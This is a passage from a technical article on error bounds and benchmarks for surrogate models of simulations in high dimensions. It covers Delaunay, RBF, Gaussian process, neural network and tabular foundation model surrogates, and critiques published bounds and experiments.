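In two dimensions with p = 1, these rates are n^(−1/4) with noise and n^(−1/2) without it, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. In twenty dimensions, they are n^(−1/22) and n^(−1/20), and halving the error takes about four million times as much data instead of one million. Noise slows the rate much less when there are many inputs, because the gaps between points then account for most of the difficulty. Stone's rates describe how error falls as the sample grows in a fixed dimension, so they don't give the error for 8,192 rows.

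### Averages are much easier

A sample far too small to predict f everywhere can still be large enough to estimate its average over the region. The simplest method, Monte Carlo, draws n points uniformly at random from the region and averages the values of f at those points. The root-mean-square error of this estimate is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of f over the region. For a given σ, this error does not depend on the number of dimensions. With 8,192 samples it is about 1.1% of σ, and four times as many samples would halve it.

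This works because the function is fixed before anyone draws the points. If the points are fixed first, a fooling function can be zero at all of them and still have a positive average. For Lipschitz functions with L = 1 and distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, Krieg and Ullrich prove that every estimate of the average from points fixed in advance has a worst-case error of at least n^(−1/d)/8. In twenty dimensions, this is 0.08 for 8,192 points. The Monte Carlo error for any function in the same class is at most 0.006, since outputs that vary by at most 1 have a σ of at most ½. But this limit applies to the typical error over repeated draws, and a particular draw may have a larger error.

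Measuring a surrogate's error also means estimating an average. If 1,000 held-back rows are a random sample of the queries that matter, their mean error typically differs from the true mean error by no more than about 3% of the standard deviation of the individual errors, whatever the dimension. An engineer can therefore know a surrogate's average error accurately even when the dimension is too high for any useful guarantee about the worst query.

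Random sampling works well for estimating averages, but Krieg and Ullrich show that it gains at most a constant factor when predicting a whole Lipschitz function of one variable. To see why, we can divide the interval into 2n equal pieces and place a small tent-shaped bump in each, pointing up or down according to a coin flip. A sample reveals the direction of at most one bump, so n samples leave at least n directions unknown, and any prediction there is a guess. Averaged over the coin flips, every method's error is at least 1/(16n), compared with 1/(4n) for the best evenly spaced points. Because this bound holds on average across the family, bad cases need not be rare.

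In high dimension, what a method can guarantee depends on how we measure error. In the dissertation *High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017), Kunsch proves that the curse remains for the largest error, even for Novak and Woźniakowski's smooth functions and for methods that choose their measurements at random. For root-mean-square error, randomised methods can need far fewer samples than methods with fixed points. Krieg and Ullrich give the example of functions whose mixed derivatives, taken at most once in each input, have mean squares over the cube that sum to at most 1. Methods with fixed points need exponentially many samples for these functions, while randomised methods need on the order of d^q samples for an expected error of ε, where d is the number of inputs and q = ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.1, q is about 2.3, so going from ten inputs to twenty multiplies the required sample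 by about five.

Some basic questions are still open. One, listed by Krieg and Ullrich, is whether estimating the average of one of Novak and Woźniakowski's smooth functions from its values at fixed points suffers from the curse at all.

### One particular function

An engineer has one simulation, not a whole class of functions. f₀ itself is not a realistic candidate for that simulation, because nothing in aerodynamics makes a wing's lift-to-drag ratio fall to zero at exactly the shapes someone chose to simulate. The actual table also rules out f₀ unless every output is zero.

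However, ruling out f₀ has a limited effect on the guarantee. Suppose the true function is never steeper than L/2, but the engineer knows only that it is never steeper than L. Adding half of f₀ to the true function, or subtracting it, gives two functions that match the table and are never steeper than L. They differ by f₀(q) at a query q, so no method can guarantee an error below half of L times the distance to the nearest training point. This holds for any such true function, including a linear one, which Delaunay interpolation predicts without error inside the convex hull, even where the guaranteed error is large.

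The guarantee can improve a lot when the function is as steep as the assumption allows. If two outputs differ by exactly L times the distance between their inputs, f must follow a straight line between those two points, so its values there are known exactly.

Further knowledge also makes the class of possible functions smaller. The impossibility results apply to methods that use only the table and the stated limits on slope or derivatives. Someone who also has the governing equations, a simulation of the same wing that takes less computation, or grounds to believe that only a few combinations of inputs matter is solving an easier problem. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) restates Novak and Woźniakowski's theorem, then points out that functions from real problems very often have more structure than such a class requires. Krieg and Ullrich, who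 defend the worst-case approach, concede that the right class is hard to choose in many applications.

The theorem still holds when a neural network trained on 8,192 runs accurately predicts a simulation with thirty inputs. The accuracy is evidence that this simulation is not one of the hard cases, or that the test queries missed the places where the error is large.

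## Error bounds that can be computed for a given surrogate

The aerodynamics group has one fitted surrogate and one table, and wants an error bound for one new wing shape. Formulas for such bounds exist for Delaunay and RBF surrogates. They combine quantities the group can calculate from the training points with constants that describe the unknown function.

### Weights in a triangle

Suppose a Delaunay triangle has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs there are 5, 6 and 8, and the query is (0.2, 0.3). The barycentric weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 are the only weights that add up to 1 and average the corners to the query. Applying them to the outputs gives the prediction, 0.5 · 5 + 0.2 · 6 + 0.3 · 8 = 6.1. Barycentric weights are never negative when the query lies inside the triangle.

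The calculation is the same in d dimensions. Subtracting one corner, x₀, from each of the others gives d edge vectors, which form the columns of a matrix A. Solving A · w = q − x₀ gives the weights of the other d corners, and the weight of x₀ is 1 minus their sum.

### A bound from curvature

*Interpolation of Sparse High-Dimensional Data* (Lux, Watson and colleagues, 2020) derives the error bound that Chang and colleagues use for this surrogate. The bound assumes that the gradient of f, the vector of its slopes along each input, changes by at most γ per unit of distance. So γ limits how sharply f can bend, just as L limits how steep it can be. If γ is 0, f is linear and the surrogate makes no error.

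Let x₀ be the corner nearest the query and r the distance between them. If the surrogate had the correct gradient at x₀, its only error would come from the curvature of f between the two points and would be at most γr²/2.

The surrogate's gradient is usually wrong, however, because it comes from the outputs at the corners. Along an edge of length ℓ that starts at x₀, the gap between f and the surrogate is zero at both ends. If the gap has slope g at x₀, the curvature of f must bring it back to zero by the other end, which is possible only if g is at most γℓ/2. The dot product of the gradient error and the edge vector is gℓ, so it is at most γℓ²/2.

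There are d edges and therefore d such limits. If E is the longest edge from x₀, the squares of the d products add up to at most d · (γE²/2)². Multiplying a vector by the transpose of A shrinks its length at most to σ_min times the original, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of A. The gradient error is therefore at most √d · γE²/(2σ_min). Over the distance r, this adds a second term to the bound:

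error ≤ γr²/2 + √d · γ · E² · r / (2σ_min).

In the triangle above, E and σ_min are both 1 and r is 0.36, so the curvature term is 0.065γ and the gradient-error term is 0.255γ.

The smallest singular value, σ_min, describes how flat the simplex is. If all the edges lie almost in one plane, σ_min is close to zero and the bound is large, because the outputs at the corners carry little information about the slope perpendicular to that plane. The ratio E/σ_min is 1 when the edges from x₀ are perpendicular and equally long, and √2 for a regular simplex with two or more dimensions. Delaunay simplices in real samples are irregular. If the coordinates of their edges were independent random numbers, the ratio would grow roughly in proportion to d.

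At fixed n, r and E also rise with d because the training points move apart, and √d rises too. Only γ can rise or fall, because it depends on the function the experimenter chooses at each dimension.

Lux and colleagues measured how these quantities change as data are added, using samples of up to 8,192 well-spread points in the unit cube. In two dimensions, r, E and σ_min all shrank at the same rate, so the simplices got smaller but kept about the same shape. In twenty dimensions, the edges hardly got shorter, but σ_min decreased, which pushes the bound up.

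In Chang and colleagues' version of the assumption, γ limits how fast each component of the gradient can change separately. The whole gradient, which has d components, can then change up to √d times as fast, so the proof covers this version only if γ is multiplied by √d.

### The best bound inside a simplex

The √d and the singular value come from the way the proof is built, and a different proof avoids them. Cao, Wen and Yuan (2022), in *Some Sharp Error Bounds for Multivariate Linear Interpolation and Extrapolation*, give the formula

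error ≤ (γ/2) · ( w₀‖x₀ − q‖² + w₁‖x₁ − q‖² + … + w_d‖x_d − q‖² )

for a query inside the simplex, where the w's are its barycentric weights. The argument starts from the query instead of a corner. The output at each corner xᵢ differs from the plane that touches f at q by at most (γ/2)‖xᵢ − q‖². Averaging the corner outputs with the barycentric weights cancels the slope of that plane, because the same weights average the corners to q. What remains is f(q), plus an error no larger than the formula allows.

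For the triangle, this gives 0.185γ instead of 0.32γ. The bound is sharp. The paraboloid (γ/2)‖x‖² has exactly this error, so no smaller bound could hold for every function with the same γ. One of the two main test functions in Chang and colleagues' experiments is a paraboloid, and for it the formula gives the Delaunay surrogate's exact error at every query inside the hull.

Waldron had already derived sharp bounds of this kind in *The error in linear interpolation at the vertices of a simplex*. According to *Error estimates for the interpolation and approximation of gradients and vector fields* (2025), Waldron's work guarantees that the Delaunay mesh minimises the pointwise error for functions with bounded second derivatives, among all the ways to join given points into simplices. The 2025 paper adds explicit error estimates, in any dimension, for interpolating gradients and vector fields.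 These estimates apply to Delaunay meshes in which no other mesh point comes close to the sphere through a simplex's corners.

Lux and colleagues also call their bound sharp, but their example uses a query outside the simplex. Inside it, the size of the bound depends on the formula. In twenty dimensions, for a simplex with one corner at the origin and one at distance 1 along each axis, the sharp bound at the centre is 0.45γ and Lux and colleagues' bound is 0.50γ. Chang and colleagues simplify Lux and colleagues' bound by replacing r, and one factor of E, with the largest diameter of any simplex in the mesh. That diameter is at least √2 here, so the simplified bound is at least 5.5γ, twelve times the sharp one.

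For a query outside the convex hull, Chang and colleagues predict at the nearest point of the hull and add L times the query's distance from the hull to the bound. The bound is therefore large for a query far outside the hull even if γ is small, and the user needs to know both L and γ.

Another option is to extend the plane of one simplex beyond its corners. Cao, Wen and Yuan (2023) study the resulting error in *The Error in Multivariate Linear Extrapolation with Applications to Derivative-Free Optimization*, because optimisation methods that work without derivatives extrapolate far more often than they interpolate. They find that the sharp bound is much harder to obtain than for interpolation, because it depends on the angles of the simplex and on where the query lies. They give a formula that is valid everywhere, though they prove it sharp only for certain positions, and they solve the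 two-input case completely.

### Two relaxations

To compute a number from their formula, Chang and colleagues need γ, which is unknown for a real simulation. They estimate it from the corners of the simplex that contains the query, using the largest of the three-point divided differences, which measure how much the slope changes from one pair of corners to another. They also replace σ_min with the average of all the singular values, because the worst case requires the gradient to change fastest in exactly the direction about which the edges give the least information, which they say seldom happens.

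The second replacement can shrink the bound a lot. A thin triangle with edges (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) has singular values of 1.42 and 0.07. Using their average, 0.74, instead of the smaller value makes the gradient-error term about ten times smaller. But the original term is large because the outputs at the corners barely constrain the slope in the triangle's narrow direction, and averaging the singular values adds no information about that slope.

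A more basic problem with estimating γ from the corners is that a linear function can fit any d + 1 outputs at the corners of a simplex, so those outputs are always consistent with zero curvature. For example, the corners of the first triangle lie on a circle with centre c = (0.5, 0.5), so the function ‖x − c‖² equals 0.5 at all three. Every divided difference is then zero, and so is the relaxed bound, but the surrogate predicts 0.5 at c, where the true value is 0.

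A coincidence like this is rare in practice, and Chang and colleagues found that the relaxed bound predicted the true error better than the original. The diameter and the √d remain in the formula, so the relaxed bound can be far too large at one query and too small at another.

*Interpolation-Based Gradient-Error Bounds for Use in Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions* (2025) also gives up a guarantee to get a more realistic bound, in this case on the error of the surrogate's gradient. A simple bound on that error grows steadily with the distance from a corner of the simplex, but in experiments the error tended to fall towards the interior. The paper therefore proposes an approximate bound that keeps its known value at the corners and follows the observed error more closely between them.

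### RBF surrogates and the power function

For RBF surrogates, the standard bound is a product of two factors. One depends only on the positions of the training points and the other only on f. The theory starts from the kernel K(x, y), the function of distance that the surrogate adds up. Each suitable kernel has a native space, a set of functions with a norm that measures how large and how irregular a function is from that kernel's point of view. If f belongs to the native space and s is the surrogate, then

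|f(q) − s(q)| ≤ P(q) · ‖f‖.

P is called the power function. For a kernel such as the bell-shaped one,

P(q)² = K(q, q) − k(q)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(q),

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of kernel values between training points, and k(q) lists the kernel values between the query and each training point. The outputs do not enter, so anyone can calculate P before running a single simulation. It is zero at every training point and rises in the gaps. Apart from a scale factor, P² is also the variance that a Gaussian process assigns to the query.

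If K(q, q) is 1, P cannot exceed 1. When the dimension rises and the kernel's width stays the same, the query is far from all the training points, k(q) falls to nearly 0, and P approaches 1. The bound then approaches ‖f‖, which also bounds the error of predicting 0 everywhere. After that, the bound can keep growing with dimension only if ‖f‖ grows.

The norm of f is unknown, but the norm of the surrogate s is easy to calculate. Wenzel recalls that s has the smallest norm of any function in the native space that matches the table. So ‖s‖ is at most ‖f‖, and using it in place of ‖f‖ makes the bound too small. In *Feature Understanding and Sparsity Enhancement via 2-Layered kernel machines (2L-FUSE)*, Camattari, Guastavino and colleagues (2025) make this substitution in a convergence bound and treat the two norms as equal. The norms are equal only if f is identical to s, in which case the error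 is zero.

A calculation with one training point shows the difference. Suppose the output there is 1 and the kernel value between that point and the query is 0.5. The surrogate predicts 0.5, its norm is 1 and P(q) is 0.87, so the substituted bound is 0.87. But a function of norm 2 can equal 1 at the training point and 2 at the query, which makes the error at the query 1.5.

A user who knows an upper limit B on ‖f‖ can get a tighter bound than P(q) · B. Camattari and colleagues also state the bound with ‖f − s‖ in place of ‖f‖. Since ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖², the error is at most P(q) · √(B² − ‖s‖²). With B = 2, this bound is exactly 1.5 in the example.

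### Theorems for small fill distances

Textbooks usually replace the power function with the fill distance h, which gives bounds of the form

|f(q) − s(q)| ≤ C · hᵏ · ‖f‖,

where k depends on the smoothness of the kernel. Li (2021), in *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation*, restates one such theorem for a kernel with 2k derivatives. It promises that a constant C exists if h is "sufficiently small". Neither the constant nor the threshold comes with a value. A fixed sample in twenty dimensions may never come near the range of h that the theorem covers.

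The version that Chang and colleagues quote does give a threshold. For a query region with fill distance h between 0 and 1, the error is at most C · ‖f‖ · h · √log(1/h). Their inputs run from −1 to 1, so the lower limits on the fill distance are twice those for the unit cube. With 8,192 points, the fill distance over the whole cube is therefore more than 1 from thirteen dimensions on, wherever the points lie. The logarithm of 1/h is then negative, so the formula has no real value.

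To make the bound computable, Chang and colleagues replace the unknown product C · ‖f‖ with the Lipschitz constant L. They choose L because it gives a reasonable scale and keeps the rate at which the bound falls with h, but no theorem connects L to C · ‖f‖. As printed, their practical formula also contains log h instead of log(1/h), so it has a real value only when h is at least 1, where the original theorem does not apply. They point out that d does not appear in the formula, although both L and h tend to increase with d.

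The assumption that f belongs to the native space also becomes stricter as the dimension d grows. For the kernels that Wenzel studies, f must have more than d/2 derivatives whose squares have finite averages. That means more than one derivative with two inputs and more than ten with twenty. The output of a simulation with a shock wave or a sudden switch between flow regimes may not have even one.

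This hidden requirement helps explain a bound that seems to avoid the curse. For n random training points, Li quotes a root-mean-square error of at most C · √log(n/δ) · n^(−1/4) · ‖f‖, with probability at least 1 − δ. The dimension d does not appear in the exponent. For 8,192 points and a probability of 95%, the factor multiplying C · ‖f‖ is 0.36 in any dimension. But the norm ‖f‖ can increase with d, and the set of functions with a finite norm changes as the required number of derivatives rises.

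Wenzel proves that if the error falls like h^β for all sufficiently dense and evenly spread samples, then f has almost β derivatives, up to the smoothness of the kernel. The user could therefore try to estimate the smoothness of f by fitting surrogates to larger and larger parts of the table and measuring β. In twenty dimensions, though, going from 256 points to 8,192 lowers the smallest possible fill distance by only 16%, which is too narrow a range to estimate the rate reliably.

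### Constants that explode

Some bounds do come with explicit constants, and these can be worse than not knowing. Luh (2018), in *An Improved Error Bound for Gaussian Interpolation*, examines a well-known bound by Madych and Nelson for the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel. For small δ, where δ measures the spacing of the points, it has the form

error ≤ a₁ · (a₂δ)^(a₃/δ) · ‖f‖.

As δ shrinks, this falls faster than any power of δ. However, a₂ and a₃ depend on G_d, where G₁ = 2 and G_d = 2d · (1 + G_{d−1}).

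| Dimension d | G_d |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 78 |
| 4 | 632 |
| 5 | 6,330 |
| 10 | about 6 billion |
| 20 | about 4 × 10²⁴ |

The exponent a₃ is proportional to 1/G_d, so the fast decline becomes extremely slow. The constant a₂ contains the factor e^(8d·G_d), which is already above 10⁸³ in two dimensions. The bound starts to fall only once a₂δ is below 1, and no sample has points that close together. Luh calls the bound meaningless in high dimensions. With these constants, it is useless for practical samples even in two dimensions, where Gaussian surrogates often work very well.

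Luh's replacement has the same form, but the constants that replace a₂ and a₃ do not depend on d. The older proof allows arbitrary points in a cube, while the new one requires a simplex around the query that contains training points in a regular pattern. The pattern of degree m consists of all points whose barycentric weights are multiples of 1/m. In a triangle, the degree 2 pattern consists of the three corners and the midpoints of the three sides.

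Luh writes that this requirement causes no trouble in theory or in practice, which is true for someone who can choose the points and evaluate enough of them. But when d is even, the proof also requires the degree m to be at least d − 5, and a pattern of degree m has (d + m)!/(d! · m!) points. For d = 20 and m = 15, that is about 3.2 billion. With 8,192 points in twenty dimensions, the highest complete pattern has degree 3. A table of simulations run earlier for another purpose will hardly ever contain a suitable pattern, even if the table is large enough.

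*A New Error Bound for Shifted Surface Spline Interpolation* (Luh, 2018) treats a relative of the thin-plate spline in the same way. The older bound for that kernel falls like ω^(1/δ), where ω is a constant below 1 that rapidly approaches 1 as d rises. The corresponding constant in the new bound approaches 1 only slowly, but the proof again depends on regularly spaced points.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

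Every bound so far needs L, γ or ‖f‖. The obvious estimate of L is the steepest slope between any two rows of the table,

L̂ = max over i, j of |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

With exact outputs, L̂ cannot exceed L, so any error in L̂ makes the bound too small. The slope between two rows is also an average along the line between them, so a function that rises steeply and falls back between the rows may show almost no slope.

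Sparse samples make this worse. If the outputs vary by at most 1 and no two training points are closer together than 1, L̂ cannot exceed 1, even if the true L is 100. In the twenty-dimensional unit cube, random points are typically 1.83 apart, and even the closest pairs in a sample of thousands are too far apart to reveal a steep change over a short distance.

A sample can also miss an entire steep region. Suppose f is steep only inside a cube that spans half the range of every input. In two dimensions, the cube fills a quarter of the input space, and a reasonably large random sample will almost certainly hit it. In twenty dimensions, it fills about one millionth, and 8,192 random points all miss it with a probability of 99.2%. It would take about three million points to have a 95% chance of placing even one inside, and one point is not enough to measure a slope there.

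The table alone gives no upper limit on L, but γ provides one if the simulation returns its gradient as well as its output at every training point. Every query is within h of a training point, so the gradient at the query differs from a known one by at most γh, and L is at most the steepest known gradient plus γh. Halving the uncertainty γh requires halving the fill distance h, so estimating L to a guaranteed accuracy suffers from the curse of dimensionality, just as predicting the function does. It also requires γ, which is no easier to know than L.

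"If f is never steeper than L, the error is at most 0.6" is a theorem. Replacing L with L̂ changes the condition to f never being steeper anywhere than it appeared to be between the rows. The data in the table cannot be used to refute this condition, because L̂ is by definition large enough for every pair of rows. Multiplying L̂ by a safety factor of two or five makes failure less likely, but there is no way to tell from the table which factor is enough. The result is therefore a heuristic estimate, which may often work but has no guarantee.

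Engineers can still test a heuristic. If none of 1,000 randomly held-back rows has an error above its estimated bound, the failure rate for queries of the same kind is probably below 0.3%. This rate does not apply to queries from an optimiser that searches for unusual shapes. If L is instead derived from the governing equations, the bound is guaranteed for every query in the region where the derivation holds.

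### Bounds for neural networks

Lux and colleagues argue that uniform bounds like theirs are largely out of reach for regression models, in which they include neural networks. Chang and colleagues cite a theorem that some two-layer network can approximate f with a number of weights that does not depend on d. But training may not find that network, or may need an exponential amount of data to do so.

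Someone who knows L can still bound the error of any prediction, whatever model it comes from. In the earlier example, two training points limited f(q) to between 5.2 and 5.6. If a network predicts 5.5 at q, its error is at most 0.3. If it predicts 5.9, its error is at least 0.3, so the user knows the prediction is wrong without running the simulation.

The network's Lipschitz constant is much easier to bound than that of f, because the network's weights are available. For a ReLU network, multiplying together the largest singular value of each weight matrix gives a valid upper bound, although it is often far too high. A low value guarantees that the network's predictions change slowly between training points. The simulation may still change quickly there, so the error bound also needs L for the simulation.

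## Experiments that fix the sample and raise the dimension

Chang and colleagues tested their surrogates on a formula, using 8,192 training points in up to twenty dimensions, and recorded both the prediction error and the error bound.

### The test function and the set-up

Each input runs from −1 to 1. With z_j = x_j − ½ for the j-th input, the test function is

f(x) = ½ · [ (z₁² + … + z_d²)/d − cos(2πωz₁) · … · cos(2πωz_d) ].

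The parameter ω controls how much f oscillates. At ω = 0, the low-variation setting, every cosine equals 1, and f is a paraboloid with its minimum, −½, where all inputs equal ½. At ω = 1, the high-variation setting, the cosines go through two full periods along each input.

Chang and colleagues took the training points from a Sobol sequence. Each query was a random point at distance 0.1 from the centre of the cube, which they call interpolation, or at distance 2, which they call extrapolation. They repeated every run with five random seeds and plotted the averages. They mention one query per run, so each plotted point seems to be the average of five errors.

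They compared Delaunay interpolation, the thin-plate RBF, a Gaussian process and a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 100 units. For each problem, they trained 100 networks and kept the one that did best on a held-out tenth of the training data. The paper gives the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as 10⁻⁸. This is probably a misprint, because a network would hardly learn at that rate. The software's default is 10⁻³, and they report using recommended settings.

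### Error and bound up to twenty dimensions

The Delaunay and network errors were small below five dimensions, where 8,192 points are still fairly dense. They rose with d and then levelled off, and their relative positions stayed roughly the same from d = 5. The Delaunay bound kept rising, so the charts need vertical axes that run up to about 1,000. The low-variation function's outputs all lie between −0.5 and 0.625, so a bound above 1.125, the width of that range, is uninformative for any prediction within it.

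At low d, the RBF surrogate was much more accurate than the others. Near the centre, with low variation, the axis for its error extends down to 10⁻¹⁴, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Most of this advantage disappeared as d increased, and it was also much smaller for the queries at distance 2. The practical RBF bound stayed above the error throughout, sometimes by a factor of about a hundred.

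For the Gaussian process, Chang and colleagues used two standard deviations as the bound. With high variation, this bound was smaller than the actual error until d reached 18 near the centre and 9 at distance 2. An engineer who checked the interval only at d = 20 would conclude that it was safe, although it is too narrow near the centre for the same function at d = 10.

### How wrong the bounds were with five inputs

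In companion runs, Chang and colleagues kept d at 5 and increased n from 256 to 16,384. These runs give the clearest comparison of the three bounds.

| Bound | Low variation, near the centre | High variation, near the centre | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaunay | 10 to 100 times the error | 10 to 100 times the error | 1,000 times the error or more |
| RBF | up to 100,000 times the error | close to the error | above the error |
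| Gaussian process | close to the error | as little as 1/100,000 of the error | close with low variation, too small with high |

The Delaunay bound did not improve as the sample grew. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that a bound computed from part of a dataset may be enough for the whole dataset. It also means that the bound did not reflect a real improvement in coverage, since 64 times as many points in five dimensions reduce the typical spacing by a factor of 2.3. This is probably because the simplified formula uses the largest simplex diameter in the mesh. A few long, thin simplices near the edge of the sample can keep that diameter large however many points are in the middle.

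The RBF formula depends only on L and the fill distance h, so it does not account for the paraboloid's smoothness. The thin-plate surrogate is much more accurate when the function is smooth, which is why the same formula can be nearly exact for the oscillating function and 100,000 times too large for the paraboloid.

The Gaussian process, by contrast, gave an interval that was about right for the paraboloid but far too narrow for the oscillating function. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a smoothness assumption that the oscillating function violates. At distance 2, with high variation, the Gaussian process's error even increased as they added data. They explain that the fitted bell-shaped functions become narrower in a denser sample, so they provide less information about points outside it.

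### Where the queries were

In two dimensions, the points within 0.1 of the centre make up 0.8% of the square. In five dimensions they make up less than two millionths of the cube, and in twenty their share is around 10⁻²⁸. A random point in the twenty-dimensional cube is about 2.6 from the centre, give or take 0.26.

The queries near the centre are therefore untypical, and they are closer to the training points than most other queries are. These queries are almost certain to lie inside the convex hull, whereas in the paper's hull count, most random queries were outside it at d = 11. The centre is also unusual for the high-variation function, because every cosine reaches its maximum absolute value, 1, there. The error curves are correct for queries near the centre, but they don't show the average or the largest error over the cube.

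Queries at distance 2 can fall inside the sampling domain, although the paper describes them as always outside it. The corners of the cube are √d from its centre, so every point at distance 2 is outside the cube for d up to 3. At d = 4 the corners are exactly at distance 2, and in higher dimensions part of the sphere of radius 2 lies inside the cube, about 10% of it at d = 10 and 60% at d = 20. At d = 20, only about 2% of the training points are as close to the centre as these queries.

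As d rises, the queries at distance 2 move from well outside the sampled region to mostly inside it. This makes prediction easier while the added inputs make it harder, so a flat error curve at that distance doesn't show that extrapolation stops getting harder. Many of the queries inside the cube are probably still outside the sample's convex hull, so predicting at them may still count as extrapolation.

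The charts also have no curve for the trivial predictor, which returns the mean of the training outputs for every input. Without that curve, a reader cannot tell whether the error levelled off at a useful value or at the trivial predictor's error.

### Five million points and up to nine inputs

A second sweep avoids several of these problems. Chahrour and Wells (2022), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Interpolation Methods for Loop-Level Calculations*, wanted fast replacements for integrals in particle physics that take a long time to compute but that a physicist can evaluate millions of times in advance. They fixed the training sample at 5 million random points in the unit cube and raised d from 2 to 9. Their function was

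f(x) = x̄ · sin(2πx₁) · … · sin(2πx_d),

where x̄ is the mean of the inputs. They drew the test points from the whole cube, as they had drawn the training points, and measured the error as

1 − R² = (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outputs from their mean).

A perfect surrogate scores 0 and the trivial predictor scores 1. Dividing by the spread of the outputs matters for this function because each added sine makes a typical output about 30% smaller. Without the division, even a useless surrogate's error would fall as d rises.

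Chahrour and Wells compared seven methods. Four were interpolators: nearest neighbour, linear interpolation on a grid, an average weighted by inverse distance, and a thin-plate RBF that used only the 150 training points nearest the query. The other three were a neural network with eight hidden layers of 64 units, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a Gaussian process that summarises the data with 2,000 representative points.

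As inputs were added, the neural network's error grew clearly less than that of the other six methods. At d = 9, those six all did very badly on this function. The approximate Gaussian process predicted values close to 0 everywhere, which is nearly the same as the trivial predictor because the outputs average about 0.

In nine dimensions most outputs are tiny and a few are large, so Chahrour and Wells trained the network on the cube root of each output, keeping its sign. Without this step, training got stuck and the network did not fit well. The same step made no significant difference to the other methods. Some of those methods were restricted to keep computation manageable, for example by using only 150 neighbours, so the sweep compares practical versions of the methods, not the best each could do with unlimited computing.

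Chahrour and Wells' sweep stops at nine dimensions, where 5 million points amount to 5.5 per axis. Chang and colleagues' 8,192 points are that dense at between five and six dimensions, roughly where their Delaunay error was levelling off. Chahrour and Wells' results therefore cannot show whether the network's advantage would survive at the lower density Chang and colleagues reached with twenty inputs.

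Chahrour and Wells do report a plateau, but at low d, whereas the error in Chang and colleagues' sweep stopped rising at high d, where data are scarce. As d fell below four, the errors of LightGBM and the approximate Gaussian process stopped improving, although the same 5 million points were much denser there. The limit is the capacity of the models. A Gaussian process with 2,000 representative points cannot reproduce every detail in 5 million rows, and a LightGBM model is built from flat steps. A larger model might do better at low d.

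The ranking also depended on the function. In six dimensions, with the same number of training points, the approximate Gaussian process did very well on a simple sum of parabolas and poorly on the product of sines. But the lowest median percentage error on all four functions that Chahrour and Wells tried came from the RBF in three dimensions and from the network in six and nine.

One of the four functions was a physics integral, the Passarino-Veltman function D₀, which describes a process with four external particles. On its nine-dimensional version, RBF, nearest neighbour and LightGBM all had a negative R², so they did worse than the trivial predictor. Extreme outputs explain part of this. The outputs' excess kurtosis, a measure of outliers that is 0 for a normal distribution, was above 9,000. Because R² uses squared errors, a few very large outputs can dominate it, and a surrogate can have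 a negative R² even if it is close to the truth at most queries.

Chahrour and Wells changed the ranges of some inputs as well as the number of inputs, so their results for this integral at three, six and nine inputs do not isolate the effect of dimension.

### Newer models and newer sweeps

Since these two studies, a new kind of surrogate, the tabular foundation model, has become common. It is a neural network trained once on a very large number of tables, usually artificial ones. A user then gives it a new table and some queries, and it predicts the outputs for those queries without further training. The best known is TabPFN, and its prior training could in principle partly make up for the shortage of data.

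Most of the recent benchmarks don't hold n fixed. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, tested TabPFN on 29 standard functions with 10, 30 and 100 inputs, but used ten training points per input, so the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 points. Across 87 comparisons, a Gaussian process had a significantly lower error in 40 and TabPFN in 37. TabPFN more often ranked the queries correctly, which can matter more to an optimiser than the size of the error. *ALABI* (2026) also began with ten points per input, for Gaussian processes in up to 64 dimensions. Its initial surrogates with 48 and 64 inputs fitted their training points well but some test points poorly.

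*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that allows a comparison at fixed n. It used either 10 or 40 training points per input dimension, so the 10-dimensional problems with 40 points per dimension and the 40-dimensional problems with 10 points per dimension both have 400 training points. The table gives median errors over 20 training sets, divided by the standard deviation of the test outputs, so the trivial predictor scores about 1. The training outputs contained a little noise.

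| Function, 400 training points | Gaussian process, 10 inputs | Gaussian process, 40 inputs | TabPFN, 10 inputs | TabPFN, 40 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 0.213 | 0.298 | 0.210 | 0.416 |
| Dixon-Price | 0.279 | 0.455 | 0.162 | 0.480 |
| Rosenbrock | 0.337 | 0.481 | 0.105 | 0.501 |

TabPFN and the Gaussian process both got worse in every row, but their errors stayed well below the trivial predictor's. TabPFN's accuracy fell more. Its error on Rosenbrock was less than a third of the Gaussian process's with ten inputs, but slightly higher than the Gaussian process's with forty. The RBF surrogate's lead in Chang and colleagues' sweep shrank similarly. A surrogate that can use fine detail in the data has the largest advantage when the data are dense enough to contain that detail.

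The Gaussian process figures come from default settings, and Johnson and colleagues found that a different kernel considerably improved the model's predictions on Dixon-Price and Rosenbrock. The table also includes only two values of the dimension, which is too few to show whether the error levels off.

With ten points per input, the Gaussian process had an error on Rosenbrock of 0.459 with ten inputs, 0.490 with twenty and 0.481 with forty. These results are surprising from a worst-case point of view, because the sample grew only in proportion to d, far more slowly than the exponential rate that a guarantee would need. But Rosenbrock is a sum of terms that each involve two neighbouring inputs, so its forty-dimensional version is much simpler than a general function of forty variables.

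An even easier way to raise d is to add inputs that have no effect. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) kept 1,500 rows and two informative inputs, and added random inputs until there were 512 in all. TabPFN had to sort the rows into two classes, and its accuracy in ranking them stayed high and stable. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that the model tended to beat LASSO, a standard method for selecting relevant inputs, at predicting numbers in a linear problem where at most ten inputs mattered. These experiments confirm that a surrogate that learns to ignore irrelevant inputs can avoid most of the harm they cause.

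Dimension and complexity are harder to separate when the extra inputs do matter. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) tested a tabular model that estimates how important each input is, rather than predicting the output. With about 1,000 rows, the correlation between its estimates and a reference calculation fell to 0.13 at 50 inputs. Results varied widely among artificial datasets with the same number of inputs, and the paper attributes the decline to structural complexity, not just the number of inputs.

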